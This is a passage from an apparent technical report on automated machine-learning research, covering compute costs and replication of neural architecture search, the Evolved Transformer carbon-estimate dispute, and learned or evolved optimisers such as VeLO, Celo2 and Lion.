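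The amount of calculation in a GPU-day also depends on the GPU. NASNet's search ran on Nvidia P100s and AmoebaNet's on older K40s, and Real and colleagues note that a P100 can be twice as fast. At that rate, AmoebaNet's evolutionary search would have taken about 1,575 GPU-days on P100s instead of 3,150, fewer than NASNet's search used.

Reported compute costs also differ in how many runs they include. AmoebaNet-A was the best model from five evolutionary runs that together took about 15,750 GPU-days, but the figure usually given for its search covers only one run. The DARTS figure covers all four of its runs.

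Even so, the compute required fell by a factor of nearly 50,000 between the first row and ENAS. The differences in error are much smaller, and some come from the final training rather than the design. When Liu and colleagues retrained the NASNet-A cell with their own code, its error was 2.83% instead of 2.65%. That 0.18-point difference is larger than the 0.16-point gap between the best NASNet and the best earlier network. Human designers were also improving, and by the time ENAS reached a perplexity of 55.8 on the Penn Treebank, a hand-designed model had reached 56.0.

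### Searching for a design and training the winner

All these figures leave out the compute needed to train the chosen network fully. For DARTS, the four search runs together took 4 GPU-days, choosing among their results took 1, and training the chosen network took 1.5. Liu and colleagues repeated that last step ten times to report an average, so evaluating the network took more compute than finding it. Training the same design on ImageNet took 12 GPU-days, three times as much as the search runs.

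In the older methods, the search used most of the compute, but the final stage also used a substantial amount. AmoebaNet's candidates trained for 25 passes through the data during the search, while the finalists were larger and trained for 600. The four days given for NASNet also apparently exclude the training of its 250 finalists.

A search also needs to be run less often than training, because once it has found a good cell, other people can train that cell for years without searching again. A dispute over the carbon footprint of one search shows how easily outsiders can misjudge the resources it used.

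### The Evolved Transformer carbon dispute

In 2019 David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang at Google used architecture search to improve the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and called the result the Evolved Transformer. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that the search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included.

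1. So and his co-workers had reported that the whole search took 979 million training steps.
2. The big version of the original Transformer takes 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100 processors. At that pace, 979 million steps take 274,120 hours, or 31 years on one such machine.
3. The machine draws 1,515 watts. Data centres on average used 1.58 times the power of their computers, mostly because of cooling, so the total is 656,347 kilowatt-hours.
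4. The average US kilowatt-hour produced 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide.

Two years later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gave figures for the search as Google had actually run it. The paper, whose co-authors included So, Le and Liang, put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes, which made the earlier estimate about 88 times too high.

| | 2019 estimate | 2021 figures |
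|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 8 P100 processors | 200 TPU v2 chips |
| Running time | 274,120 hours | 6.8 days |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| Energy | 656 MWh | 7.5 MWh |
| CO₂ per kilowatt-hour | 0.433 kg | 0.431 kg |
| Total | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

The larger error was in step 2. The search compared candidates on a proxy task, using small models with about 64 million weights each, and scaled up only the designs it selected. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every training step ran at the pace of a full-size model with 213 million weights. Patterson and colleagues calculate that this error alone made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. They add that the proxy was easy to miss in the original paper.

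The rest of the gap, a factor of about 4.7, comes from Google's equipment. The search ran on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, in a data centre with little overhead. The difference in overhead accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves roughly 3.3 for the more efficient chips. Cleaner electricity made almost no difference, as the table shows.

The correction came from the company that had run the search, and outsiders could not check its power measurements. But Strubell and colleagues' paper supports it. They also estimated the search time from a smaller Transformer's training speed on a TPU and got 32,623 hours. Google ran 200 chips for 6.8 days, which is 32,640 chip-hours. The match may be partly luck, because the first figure counts cores and the second counts chips, but it puts the processor time in the right range. Strubell and colleagues had no public data on how much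 power a TPU draws, so they left that row's carbon column blank, and the figure that spread was the one for ordinary graphics processors. The 2021 paper thanks Strubell for suggesting improvements.

A developer needs only one architecture search for each combination of problem and search space, not one for every model trained. The 2019 paper nevertheless listed the search under the heading "Training one model", and according to Patterson and colleagues, the popular press reported the number as the emissions from training a single model. The Evolved Transformer search used about 250 times as much energy as it took to train the resulting medium-sized translation model on Google's hardware, but only 3% as much as it took to train Meena, a Google chatbot built on the same design. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the Evolved Transformer cut the emissions from training Meena by 48.5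 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

Strubell and colleagues had judged the benefit very differently, noting that the search raised the best translation score by just 0.1 points, for at least $150,000 of computing time at cloud prices. Both descriptions are accurate, because a better design can be used to raise quality or to save computation. At equal accuracy, the medium-sized Evolved Transformer used 25% less energy than the big version of the original Transformer. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) puts the Evolved Transformer at about 1.3 times the speed of the original, and Primer, a design found by another search in 2021, at 4.2 times.

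Anyone who judges automated research by how much compute it uses could make a similar mistake. Strubell and colleagues were careful, published their formula and had the correct number of training steps. They still estimated the equivalent of 91,000 GPU-days for a search that took 1,360 chip-days, because they didn't know how large the models were. A regulator who knew only that a company's agents had run a million experiments would need the company's own records of model sizes, hardware and repeated runs to work out how much compute the agents had used.

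Even if the records were accurate, compute would measure the resources a search uses, not its results. A threshold anywhere between 1 and 20,000 GPU-days would have covered the 2016 controller search but missed ENAS, which performed the same task two years later with a lower error rate.

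## Replication studies of architecture search

In 2019, four research groups re-examined published architecture-search methods on the standard tests. They found that most of the reported gains came from the search space and the training recipe, which people had largely designed, and that the search itself added little. Later benchmarks, in which the best architectures were already known, showed that some search methods modestly outperform random choice.

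The studies use two random baselines. Random sampling draws one architecture and trains it, so it takes no search time, and its expected score is the average for the search space. Random search draws many architectures, compares them and keeps the best. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, recommend reporting both. If a method can't beat random sampling, its search has not improved on the average architecture in the space. If it beats only random sampling, random search with the same compute would have done at least as well.

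### Twelve papers and a stronger baseline

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018. To reproduce a result exactly, another team needs the search code, the code that trains the final network, a record of any hyperparameter tuning, and the random seeds, the numbers that fix every random choice in a run. Six papers came with search code and seven with training code. None came with seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of them exactly.

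Earlier papers had also tried very few random architectures. On the text task, Pham and colleagues had tried one and Liu and colleagues had tried eight. Li and Talwalkar ran random search with early stopping, a version of successive halving, in the DARTS search space with about as much compute as DARTS used. This search tried more than 300 architectures for text and more than 700 for images. They also tested random search with weight sharing, which trains one set of shared weights on random architectures, uses those weights to score thousands of other random architectures, and retrains the best from scratch.

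| Method | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Test error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline (Liu and colleagues) | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% (single result) |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Adding early stopping alone to random search closed about four-fifths of its gap with DARTS on text and about half on images. Random search with weight sharing beat DARTS on text and came close on images, without a controller or a gradient search over designs.

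But luck also helped the random searches. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the weight-sharing version with new seeds, its perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5. Six runs on images gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%. The table shows the best of the six, and all of them were worse than the DARTS rerun. Li and Talwalkar had also tuned the method's own settings, which cut the average error of its finalists from 3.45% to 3.03%. The results show that a much simpler program comes close to DARTS on images, but not that it equals DARTS.

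DARTS's published scores held up in a rerun, but its method of choosing among the final designs looked fragile. Of the four designs, the one that ranked first after 100 passes through the training data ranked last after 600. The experiments took several months and tens of thousands of dollars, which helps explain why so few papers had repeated their own experiments.

### Single random picks and shared weights

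In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used an easier test, in which a search method had to beat one randomly chosen architecture. They ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO (which learns to predict an architecture's accuracy) ten times each with different seeds, then trained the architectures the searches found and random ones in the same way.

| Method | Validation perplexity, Penn Treebank | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
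|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 60.13 | 96.44% |
| ENAS | 59.88 | 96.79% |
| DARTS | 60.61 | 96.62% |
| NAO | 61.99 | 96.86% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that the search methods do about as well as picking architectures at random. This holds for text, where NAO was clearly worse than random selection and the other two methods were indistinguishable from it. On images, however, their own significance tests suggest that ENAS and NAO beat random selection, though only by about 0.4 percentage points.

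They traced part of the problem to weight sharing. To find out whether shared weights rank candidates correctly, they needed the true ranking, so they cut the text search space to 32 designs and trained every one ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here C is the number of pairs of designs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The average over ten runs was −0.004, so using the shared weights to pick the better of two designs was no more accurate than a coin toss. For image networks, tau fell from 0.441 in the smallest space to 0.195 in the largest, so the shared weights ordered about 72% and 60% of pairs correctly. An earlier study had found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, but it trained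 the shared weights differently and checked only a small sample of designs.

Yu and colleagues then gave ENAS and NAO each candidate's true accuracy instead of its shared-weight score. The best design from ten ENAS runs improved from rank 96,939 to rank 4,610 out of 423,624, and NAO's best improved from 19,552 to 3,543. About 77% of designs are worse than the one at rank 96,939, so ENAS with shared weights had a 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, chance of beating the best of ten random picks. With accurate scores, it had a 90% chance. The controller could learn, but the shared-weight scores it learned from were poor. Without weight sharing, however, researchers have to train the candidates separately, which ENAS was designed to avoid.

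### Training recipes and narrow search spaces

*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight methods with random sampling on five image datasets. Each comparison used the method's own search space and training recipe for both the searched and the random designs. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched designs did worse than the random ones. Only P-DARTS beat random sampling on all five datasets. Most of the methods' settings had been tuned on CIFAR-10 and may not have suited the other datasets.

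The training recipe affected accuracy much more than the search did. Yang and colleagues took eight random designs from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with a plain recipe, then with a full set of tricks: cutout and other image distortions, more filters, extra outputs partway through the network, random dropping of connections, and 1,500 passes through the data instead of 600. The full recipe raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, while the largest gain from any search on the same data was 0.69 points. One of the eight designs reached 98.15% with the full recipe, 0.25 points below the best published result.

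They also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space with DARTS's own recipe. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. DARTS's published error of 2.76%, or 97.24% accuracy, is within one standard deviation of the random designs' average.

Differences this small are hard to measure. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs twice with different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and about a quarter of all pairs of designs swapped rank. They replaced the space's operations with deliberately clumsy ones, including 11 × 11 filters, and average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Much of the accuracy evidently came from the overall layout, which people had fixed before the search began. The number of stacked cells, also a human choice, affected accuracy much more than the design of the cell.

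The narrow search space explains much of what the other groups found. If nearly every candidate is good, a random pick scores well and even a perfect search can add only about half a point. Errors in the shared-weight scores can easily hide differences that small. A high score from such a space therefore mostly reflects the skill of the people who designed it.

### Splitting a reported gain

Suppose a paper compares a hand-designed network that scores 94.0% with a searched network that scores 97.5%, and credits the search with the whole 3.5 points. The networks differ in their training recipes and in the spaces they came from. Three more measurements are enough to divide the gain among the recipe, the space and the search. The figures below are invented, but the effects of the recipe and the search are similar in size to those that Yang and colleagues measured.

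| Network | Training recipe | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | Old | 94.0% | |
| Hand-designed | New | 96.5% | 2.5 (recipe) |
| Average random pick from the search space | New | 97.2% | 0.7 (search space) |
| Best design from random search, same compute | New | 97.4% | 0.2 (trying many designs) |
| Best design from the new search method | New | 97.5% | 0.1 (search method) |

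The recipe accounts for 71% of the gain and the search space for 20%. Searching accounts for the remaining 9%, including 3% from the new method's advantage over random search. That advantage is 0.1 points, which is less than the typical change from retraining a network with another seed.

The split depends partly on the order of the steps. If an average random pick scored 95.0% with the old recipe, changing the search space first would add 1.0 points and changing the recipe afterwards would add 2.2. The shares credited to the recipe and the search space are therefore approximate, but the search adds 0.3 points in either order.

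### How DARTS collapses

A search can also produce a design worse than a random pick. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on four small search spaces and three image datasets. Three of the spaces were subsets of the original DARTS space, so they should have been easier to search, but DARTS filled most of the cell with skip connections, which copy their input forward and have no weights to train. In the fourth space, each connection could be either a filter or "noise", an operation that replaces its input with random numbers. On CIFAR-10, DARTS chose noise for five of the eight connections in its main cell, and the average test error was 6.95%.

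The validation error of the blended network kept falling, so the search was going well by its own measure. Zela and colleagues also built a space of only 81 designs and trained all of them in advance. DARTS came close to the best design, but after about 40 passes through the data it chose worse ones, even though the validation error did not rise.

Their explanation concerns the last step, when DARTS replaces each blend of operations with a single one. If c is the curvature of the validation loss around the blended solution, a move of length d away from it raises the loss by roughly

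$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,d^2$$

The same move does ten times the damage if the curvature is ten times as high. Across 24 designs from one of the search spaces, curvature and test error had a correlation of 0.867. Stopping the search when curvature rose sharply gave stronger evidence, because it lowered the average error in every combination of search space and dataset, in one case from 4.66% to 3.05%.

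Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DARTS-*, suspect a more direct cause, which is that skip connections have an unfair advantage during the search and easily become dominant. They add a separate skip connection alongside the candidates to remove that advantage.

Zela and colleagues' remedy, RobustDARTS, runs four searches with different amounts of regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as the courier firm's λ) and keeps the result that does best on validation data. The original DARTS lost to random search with weight sharing in 9 of the 12 combinations, while a version of RobustDARTS won in 8. In the full DARTS space, the remedy made no real difference on CIFAR-10, the dataset Liu and colleagues had used to develop DARTS, but it cut the error on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, from 20.58% to 18.01%. The collapse could therefore be fixed, but tests on CIFAR-10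 alone would have missed much of the benefit.

### Benchmarks on which search beats random choice

*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) made repeated tests practical by training every design in a search space in advance. The team trained about 423,000 cells on CIFAR-10 with one recipe, three times at each of four training lengths, which produced more than 5 million trained models and took over 100 TPU-years. Other researchers can now look up a design's accuracy in milliseconds instead of training it. Because everyone uses the same space and recipe, a difference in results has to come from the search method or from chance.

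Ying and colleagues ran each method 500 times. Three methods overtook random search after the equivalent of training about 25 designs: regularised evolution (the method behind AmoebaNet), SMAC, and BOHB (which adds a TPE-style choice of candidates to Hyperband). They reached random search's final result about five times as fast and then kept improving. Reinforcement learning also beat random search, but improved more slowly. TPE did no better than random search. Hyperband did not give its usual speed-up, because short training runs ranked the designs poorly.

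Evolutionary search suits this space because similar cells tend to have similar accuracy. A random draw has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding one of the very best cells, but about 35% of the space is within six small changes of one. A program that keeps good cells and alters them slightly can therefore move towards the best.

Even a perfect search of the table would gain only 1.2 percentage points over a design that people already had. The best cell averaged 94.32% accuracy, while a cell modelled on ResNet, a standard hand-designed network, scored 93.12%. The networks in the table were trained without cutout or other compute-intensive techniques, so their accuracies are well below the records of the time.

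Methods with shared weights still have to train those weights, so they can't run on the lookup table alone. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) was built to accommodate these methods, with a smaller space of 15,625 cells. The DARTS space is far too large to train in full, but White and colleagues describe a benchmark for it based on 60,000 trained designs, with a statistical model that predicts the accuracy of the rest.

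Search has beaten random choice on other tasks too. In *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), where the task was to label every pixel of an image, 20 designs from a trained controller reliably scored higher than 20 random ones. The survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes random search as less efficient than both evolutionary and weight-sharing methods. These results are compatible with the earlier criticism if the value of a search depends on how much the candidates differ and how accurately the program can score them.

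### Reassessments in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has largely accepted the criticism. *FX-DARTS* (2025) treats the narrow DARTS space and the dominant effect of training tricks as known problems, and tries to widen the space. *confopt* (2025) tested seven gradient-based methods on nine variants of the DARTS space and found no stable ranking. On some pairs of variants, the methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. This is a serious problem for the many papers whose claims to improve on DARTS rest on tests in its original space.

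The 2026 survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* still says that random search "often matches or even surpasses" structured methods on a fixed budget. It relies on the familiar argument that only a few hyperparameters matter much, so the claim adds little new evidence about architectures.

Some papers now report their experiments more carefully. *LESS* (2026), which describes a fast evolutionary search, treats each complete search as one observation. It reports 16 searches with different seeds, then a separate replication with eight more, and excludes earlier development runs from the total.

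### Controls for a claim of automated discovery

Lindauer and Hutter turned the lessons of 2019 into a checklist of 14 practices for releasing code, comparing methods and reporting details. They declined to single out flawed papers, and suggested instead that readers open five recent ones at random, where they would very likely find most of the problems. One item gives a formula for the full cost of a search:

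$$k\,(T_{\text{search}} + T_{\text{valid}}) + T_{\text{final}}$$

Here k is the number of searches, T_search is the time each search takes, T_valid is the time to check each result and T_final is the time to train the winner. For DARTS on CIFAR-10, the times given earlier add up to 6.5 GPU-days, rather than the 4 in the usual tables. Lindauer and Hutter would add any time spent tuning the search method for a new data set.

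The same problems can arise when a research agent reports a better architecture or training method. A self-improvement threshold that counts such discoveries could credit the agent with gains that came from a longer training run or from a search space that people had prepared. Before counting a discovery, an assessor should ask for these controls:

1. **The old design with the new recipe.** The developer retrains the previous best design with the same data, training time and tricks as the new one.
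2. **Random baselines.** Random sampling and random search use the same space and, for random search, the same compute. They should also meet the same practical limits. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) accepts only random networks whose running time is within a millisecond of the target.
3. **Repeated searches.** Retraining one winning design does not show whether the search would find another. If results vary between searches with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, detecting a true gain of 0.2 points takes about 16 searches per method (for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level). Expensive projects rarely manage that many, although *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), which describes a research agent, does report two reruns of its full search process.
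4. **Fresh tests.** The final score comes from data that played no part in the search, and from at least one task on which nobody developed the method.
5. **Removal of parts.** The developer removes or replaces one component at a time, including the language model if there is one, and measures the loss.
6. **Full costs.** The total includes failed runs, repeated searches, tuning and the checking of finalists.
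7. **Code, seeds and human choices.** Another team needs the code, settings and seeds to repeat the work, and a record of what people fixed in advance. A company that keeps these secret could give them to an outside auditor.

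## Learned optimisers and learning rules found by search

The searches described so far change a model's settings or structure but not the rule that updates its weights. Since the 1990s researchers have tried to automate the design of that rule too, either by training a neural network to make the updates or by searching for a short program that does. Both approaches have produced optimisers that did very well in their inventors' tests, but later tests with larger models or better-tuned alternatives mostly found much smaller gains or none. In 2021 a Google team had a group of optimisers train one another from random starting points, which is about as close as AutoML has come to recursive self-improvement.

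### Training an optimiser

Ordinary training moves each weight against its gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that weight. In the courier firm's model with no penalty, the gradient is 10w − 26. With a learning rate of 0.05, a weight that starts at 0 moves to 1.3, then 1.95, then 2.275, halving its distance from the best value (2.6) each time. Adam, the usual rule for large networks, uses running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient to give each weight its own step size. AdamW, a version of Adam, also pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

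The network in a learned optimiser takes in the gradient and other information and outputs the change to each weight. Finding its own weights, θ, takes two loops. The inner loop uses the optimiser to train a model for N steps. The outer loop scores the result, adjusts θ and starts again with other models. Over M training tasks, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell_i\big(w_{i,N}(\theta)\big)$$

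where w_{i,N}(θ) stands for the weights of the i-th model after N updates and ℓ_i is its loss. People choose what the loss measures, and the choice matters. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimiser scored on training loss reduced that loss faster than existing methods but did poorly on test data.

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent network as the optimiser and trained it by backpropagating through the training runs it controlled. The network beat standard hand-designed optimisers on the tasks it was trained on, and it also worked on new tasks with a similar structure. But those runs were as short as 20 steps, while training a useful model takes thousands.

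Longer runs are difficult because the outer loop has to trace the effect of θ through every inner step, and the effects multiply:

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_N}\left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{N}\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial w_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial\theta}$$

If most factors in the product are smaller than 1, it shrinks towards zero, and if most are larger than 1, it grows very large. The courier firm's model can switch abruptly between the two at a learning rate of 0.2. With a learning rate of α, each step multiplies the distance from the best weight by 1 − 10α, so the avoidable error after N steps is 33.8(1 − 10α)^{2N}. After 100 steps, it is about 0.00000002 for α = 0.19 and more than 6 billion for α = 0.21. The slope of the error with respect to α is nearly zero just below 0.2 and enormous just above it, so it gives little help in deciding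 how far to change α.

Stopping the inner runs early keeps the product short, but it favours optimisers that make quick early progress over those that finish well. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* used evolution strategies instead. The program draws a small random change ε, runs the inner loop once with θ + ε and once with θ − ε, and compares the losses. Averaged over m such pairs, the estimated gradient is

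$$\frac{1}{2m\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big[L(\theta+\epsilon_k)-L(\theta-\epsilon_k)\big]\,\epsilon_k$$

where L is the outer loss and σ is the typical size of the changes. The average smooths out the cliffs, and the program never has to trace an effect back through the steps. The drawback is that it needs a great many inner runs.

### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) used about 100 times as much compute as that earlier project. VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimiser", has two levels. A tiny network calculates the update for each weight, and a larger recurrent network for each block of weights controls how the tiny ones behave. The recurrent network also receives the training loss and the fraction of training completed. The user supplies only the total number of steps.

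A program generated the training tasks by combining types of network, data sets, loss functions and details such as depth and width. The mix included image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimisers, and was weighted towards tasks that ran quickly. The outer loop ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips around the world, using about 4,000 TPU-months in total, or some 120,000 chip-days. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts this at roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

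Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. Measured in training steps, VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, more than 4 times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 trials of NAdamW, a variant of AdamW that uses Nesterov momentum. Without being programmed to do so, VeLO increased its step sizes gradually at the start of training and reduced them towards the end.

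The paper also reports VeLO's weaknesses. VeLO used about twice as much memory as Adam, and its advantage disappeared on models above about 500 million weights and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned rival optimiser. On a wider set of 109 tasks, its median speed-up was 2.2, against 1.75 for the heavily tuned NAdamW. But on its worst 5% of tasks, VeLO ran at a fiftieth of the baseline speed or less, while NAdamW was at least as fast as the baseline on nearly all of the tasks. Metz and colleagues warn that a different choice of tasks could make any optimiser look the strongest.

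### The 2023 re-evaluation

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four larger jobs from a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, recognising ImageNet photographs and predicting the properties of molecules. The paper compared VeLO with five standard optimisers at default settings. Each optimiser had a fixed amount of time to reach a target, and an optimiser that was the fastest on all four jobs would score 1.

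| Optimiser | Training targets reached | Training score | Validation targets reached | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 0.36 | 2 of 4 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 1 of 4 | 0.19 | 3 of 4 | 0.71 |

Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO trains no faster than competing optimisers and does not consistently reach a lower loss. They also disputed the claim that it needs no tuning. When they set VeLO's expected number of steps to 75% of those available, it reached the training target it had previously missed on the advertising job, but no longer reached the one on the molecule job. Metz and colleagues had described the number of steps as VeLO's only hyperparameter, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as tuning. Still, having to try several values makes VeLO less convenient than promised.

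VeLO did better on validation than that conclusion suggests, reaching more targets than any of the standard optimisers. Rezk and colleagues suspect this was a side effect of slow training, because several of the jobs are prone to overfitting and VeLO completed fewer steps in the time allowed. When they compared optimisers by steps instead of time, VeLO's validation score fell to 0.39, below Adam's 0.50. The standard optimisers were also untuned. On ImageNet, VeLO reached 72.9% validation accuracy, while a tuned configuration reached 77.5%.

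The two evaluations differ mainly in that the 83 small tasks resembled VeLO's training tasks and the four MLCommons jobs did not. Generality matters because VeLO can recover the compute used to train it only by saving compute on new jobs. If it is s times as fast as Adam, it saves a fraction 1 − 1/s of the compute Adam would need. At four times Adam's speed, VeLO would recover its 4,000 TPU-months after jobs that would take Adam about 5,300 TPU-months. At 1.1 times the speed, the figure rises to 44,000. The jobs would also have to exclude very large models, where savings would be most valuable.

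### Cheaper successors

Metz and colleagues correctly predicted that training an optimiser would come to need far less compute, as architecture search had. The optimiser in *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) took 24 GPU-hours to train, and Celo2 took 4.5 the following year. VeLO had taken about 2.9 million chip-hours, roughly 650,000 times as many as Celo2, though the chips differ.

Celo2 was trained on four image datasets shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. It still stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the models used in its own training, and outperformed AdamW and VeLO. On an ImageNet task, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It was also competitive with Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser.

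Celo2 achieved this partly by automating less. VeLO sets its own step sizes, but Celo2's users choose the learning rate and its schedule, because learned schedules had not generalised to large models. In the tests, each optimiser was normally tried with seven learning rates. Celo2 also borrows a processing step from Muon and uses AdamW to update some weights. Each addition improved on the plain version, and the learned part is now one component of a largely hand-designed optimiser.

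### Optimisers that trained themselves

A learned optimiser is itself a network that needs training, so in principle it could replace Adam in the outer loop that trains learned optimisers. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* tested this in 2020 by using an already trained optimiser to train new ones. It did about as well as Adam for 10,000 outer steps, but the new optimisers got worse when training continued beyond that.

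In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed Adam from the process. They gave ten optimisers random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the program picked two and compared them on 100 tasks. It kept the better one's weights and choice of trainer, but half the time it replaced that trainer with another chosen at random. The run took ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores.

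At first the optimisers learned slowly or diverged, as expected, since both they and the optimisers training them were random networks. After several days, they were about as good as Adam with one fixed learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster because better optimisers were training them, which is recursion in the sense defined earlier. They ended up outperforming Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task.

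But only the optimisers' weights fed back into later rounds. People had fixed the tasks, the design of the optimiser network and the selection rule before the run. A better optimiser finds good values of θ sooner, but it does not change which values are best for a given design and set of tasks. As the optimisers approach those values, each round can improve them less, so the r in the earlier series must eventually fall below 1. The speed-up within the run is therefore compatible with a low limit on how good the optimisers can become.

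The reported gains are also limited to the kinds of task in the training set. The paper describes no run of the same set-up with Adam as the trainer, so we can't tell whether the loop saved any compute.

In 2022, the VeLO team tried to use VeLO to train a new copy of itself on about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, but the run diverged after about 500 steps. VeLO did train an older type of learned optimiser, which kept improving, and VeLO matched or beat Adam on most of the small cases. Metz and colleagues think training an optimiser was too unlike VeLO's other tasks. Noise was also a problem. Averaging over four times as many tasks per step made a smaller version of the experiment more stable, though VeLO still lagged behind well-tuned Adam. The team concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach".

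If a self-improvement threshold applied whenever AI systems train their successors without a hand-written optimiser, it would have covered the 2021 run. That run produced an optimiser somewhat better than tuned Adam on familiar tasks. It would be more useful to measure how much each round improves the next, and whether the loop can change anything besides the weights.

### AutoML-Zero and Lion

Researchers can also search for learning rules written as ordinary code, which are easier to read and reuse than a trained network. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms. Each candidate program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from the right answers. The search built these programs from 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level. The researchers deliberately left out machine-learning concepts and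 even derivatives.

Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even for a trivial task, as few as one in 10¹² may work, and a processor core testing 10,000 programs a second would take about three years to try that many. Random search therefore made little progress, unlike in the narrow architecture spaces where nearly every candidate was good. Evolution did much better, starting from empty programs and producing a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent.

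Evolution then found programs that used techniques such as normalised gradients and averaged weights to beat a simple network of this kind on simplified image tasks. When data were scarce, it added noise in a way that resembles dropout, a common defence against overfitting. When training had to be fast, it reduced the learning rate over time. People already knew all these techniques. AutoML-Zero showed that a search could find them with far less human design, but the techniques did not advance the state of the art.

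A Google team with several of the same members then searched for update rules alone. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, describe the result, an optimiser called Lion. With g as the gradient, m as a running average of past gradients and η as the learning rate, each step is

$$u=\text{sign}(0.9\,m+0.1\,g),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(u+\lambda w),\qquad m\leftarrow 0.99\,m+0.01\,g$$

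The sign function keeps only the direction of the blend. If m is 0.5 and the new gradient is −3, the blend is 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15, so u is 1. A gradient of −6 would give −0.15, so u would be −1. Apart from the λ term, which pulls weights towards zero, every weight moves by η at each step. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

The search started from AdamW rather than an empty program. The best of 2 million random programs the team had tested was still much worse than AdamW. Evolution beat random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, though each used four times as much compute as evolution did. Many architecture-search papers lacked baselines like these. The full search took about 3,000 TPU-days.

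People did much of the remaining work. Each candidate program trained for up to 20 minutes on one chip, but the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. In about half of 50 searches, the programs soon began to improve on the small tasks while getting worse on a check task about 500 times as large. The team therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks, then simplified the winner by hand to produce Lion, removing an arcsine, for example.

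Chen and colleagues reported that Lion reduced pre-training compute by a factor of up to 5 for image models and up to 2 for language models. They found no statistically significant advantage over AdamW on some large language and image-text data sets. Google has used Lion in its search advertising system. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, though it kept parts of Adam and judged candidates on training runs of only 500 steps.

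### How speed-ups shrink under fair tuning

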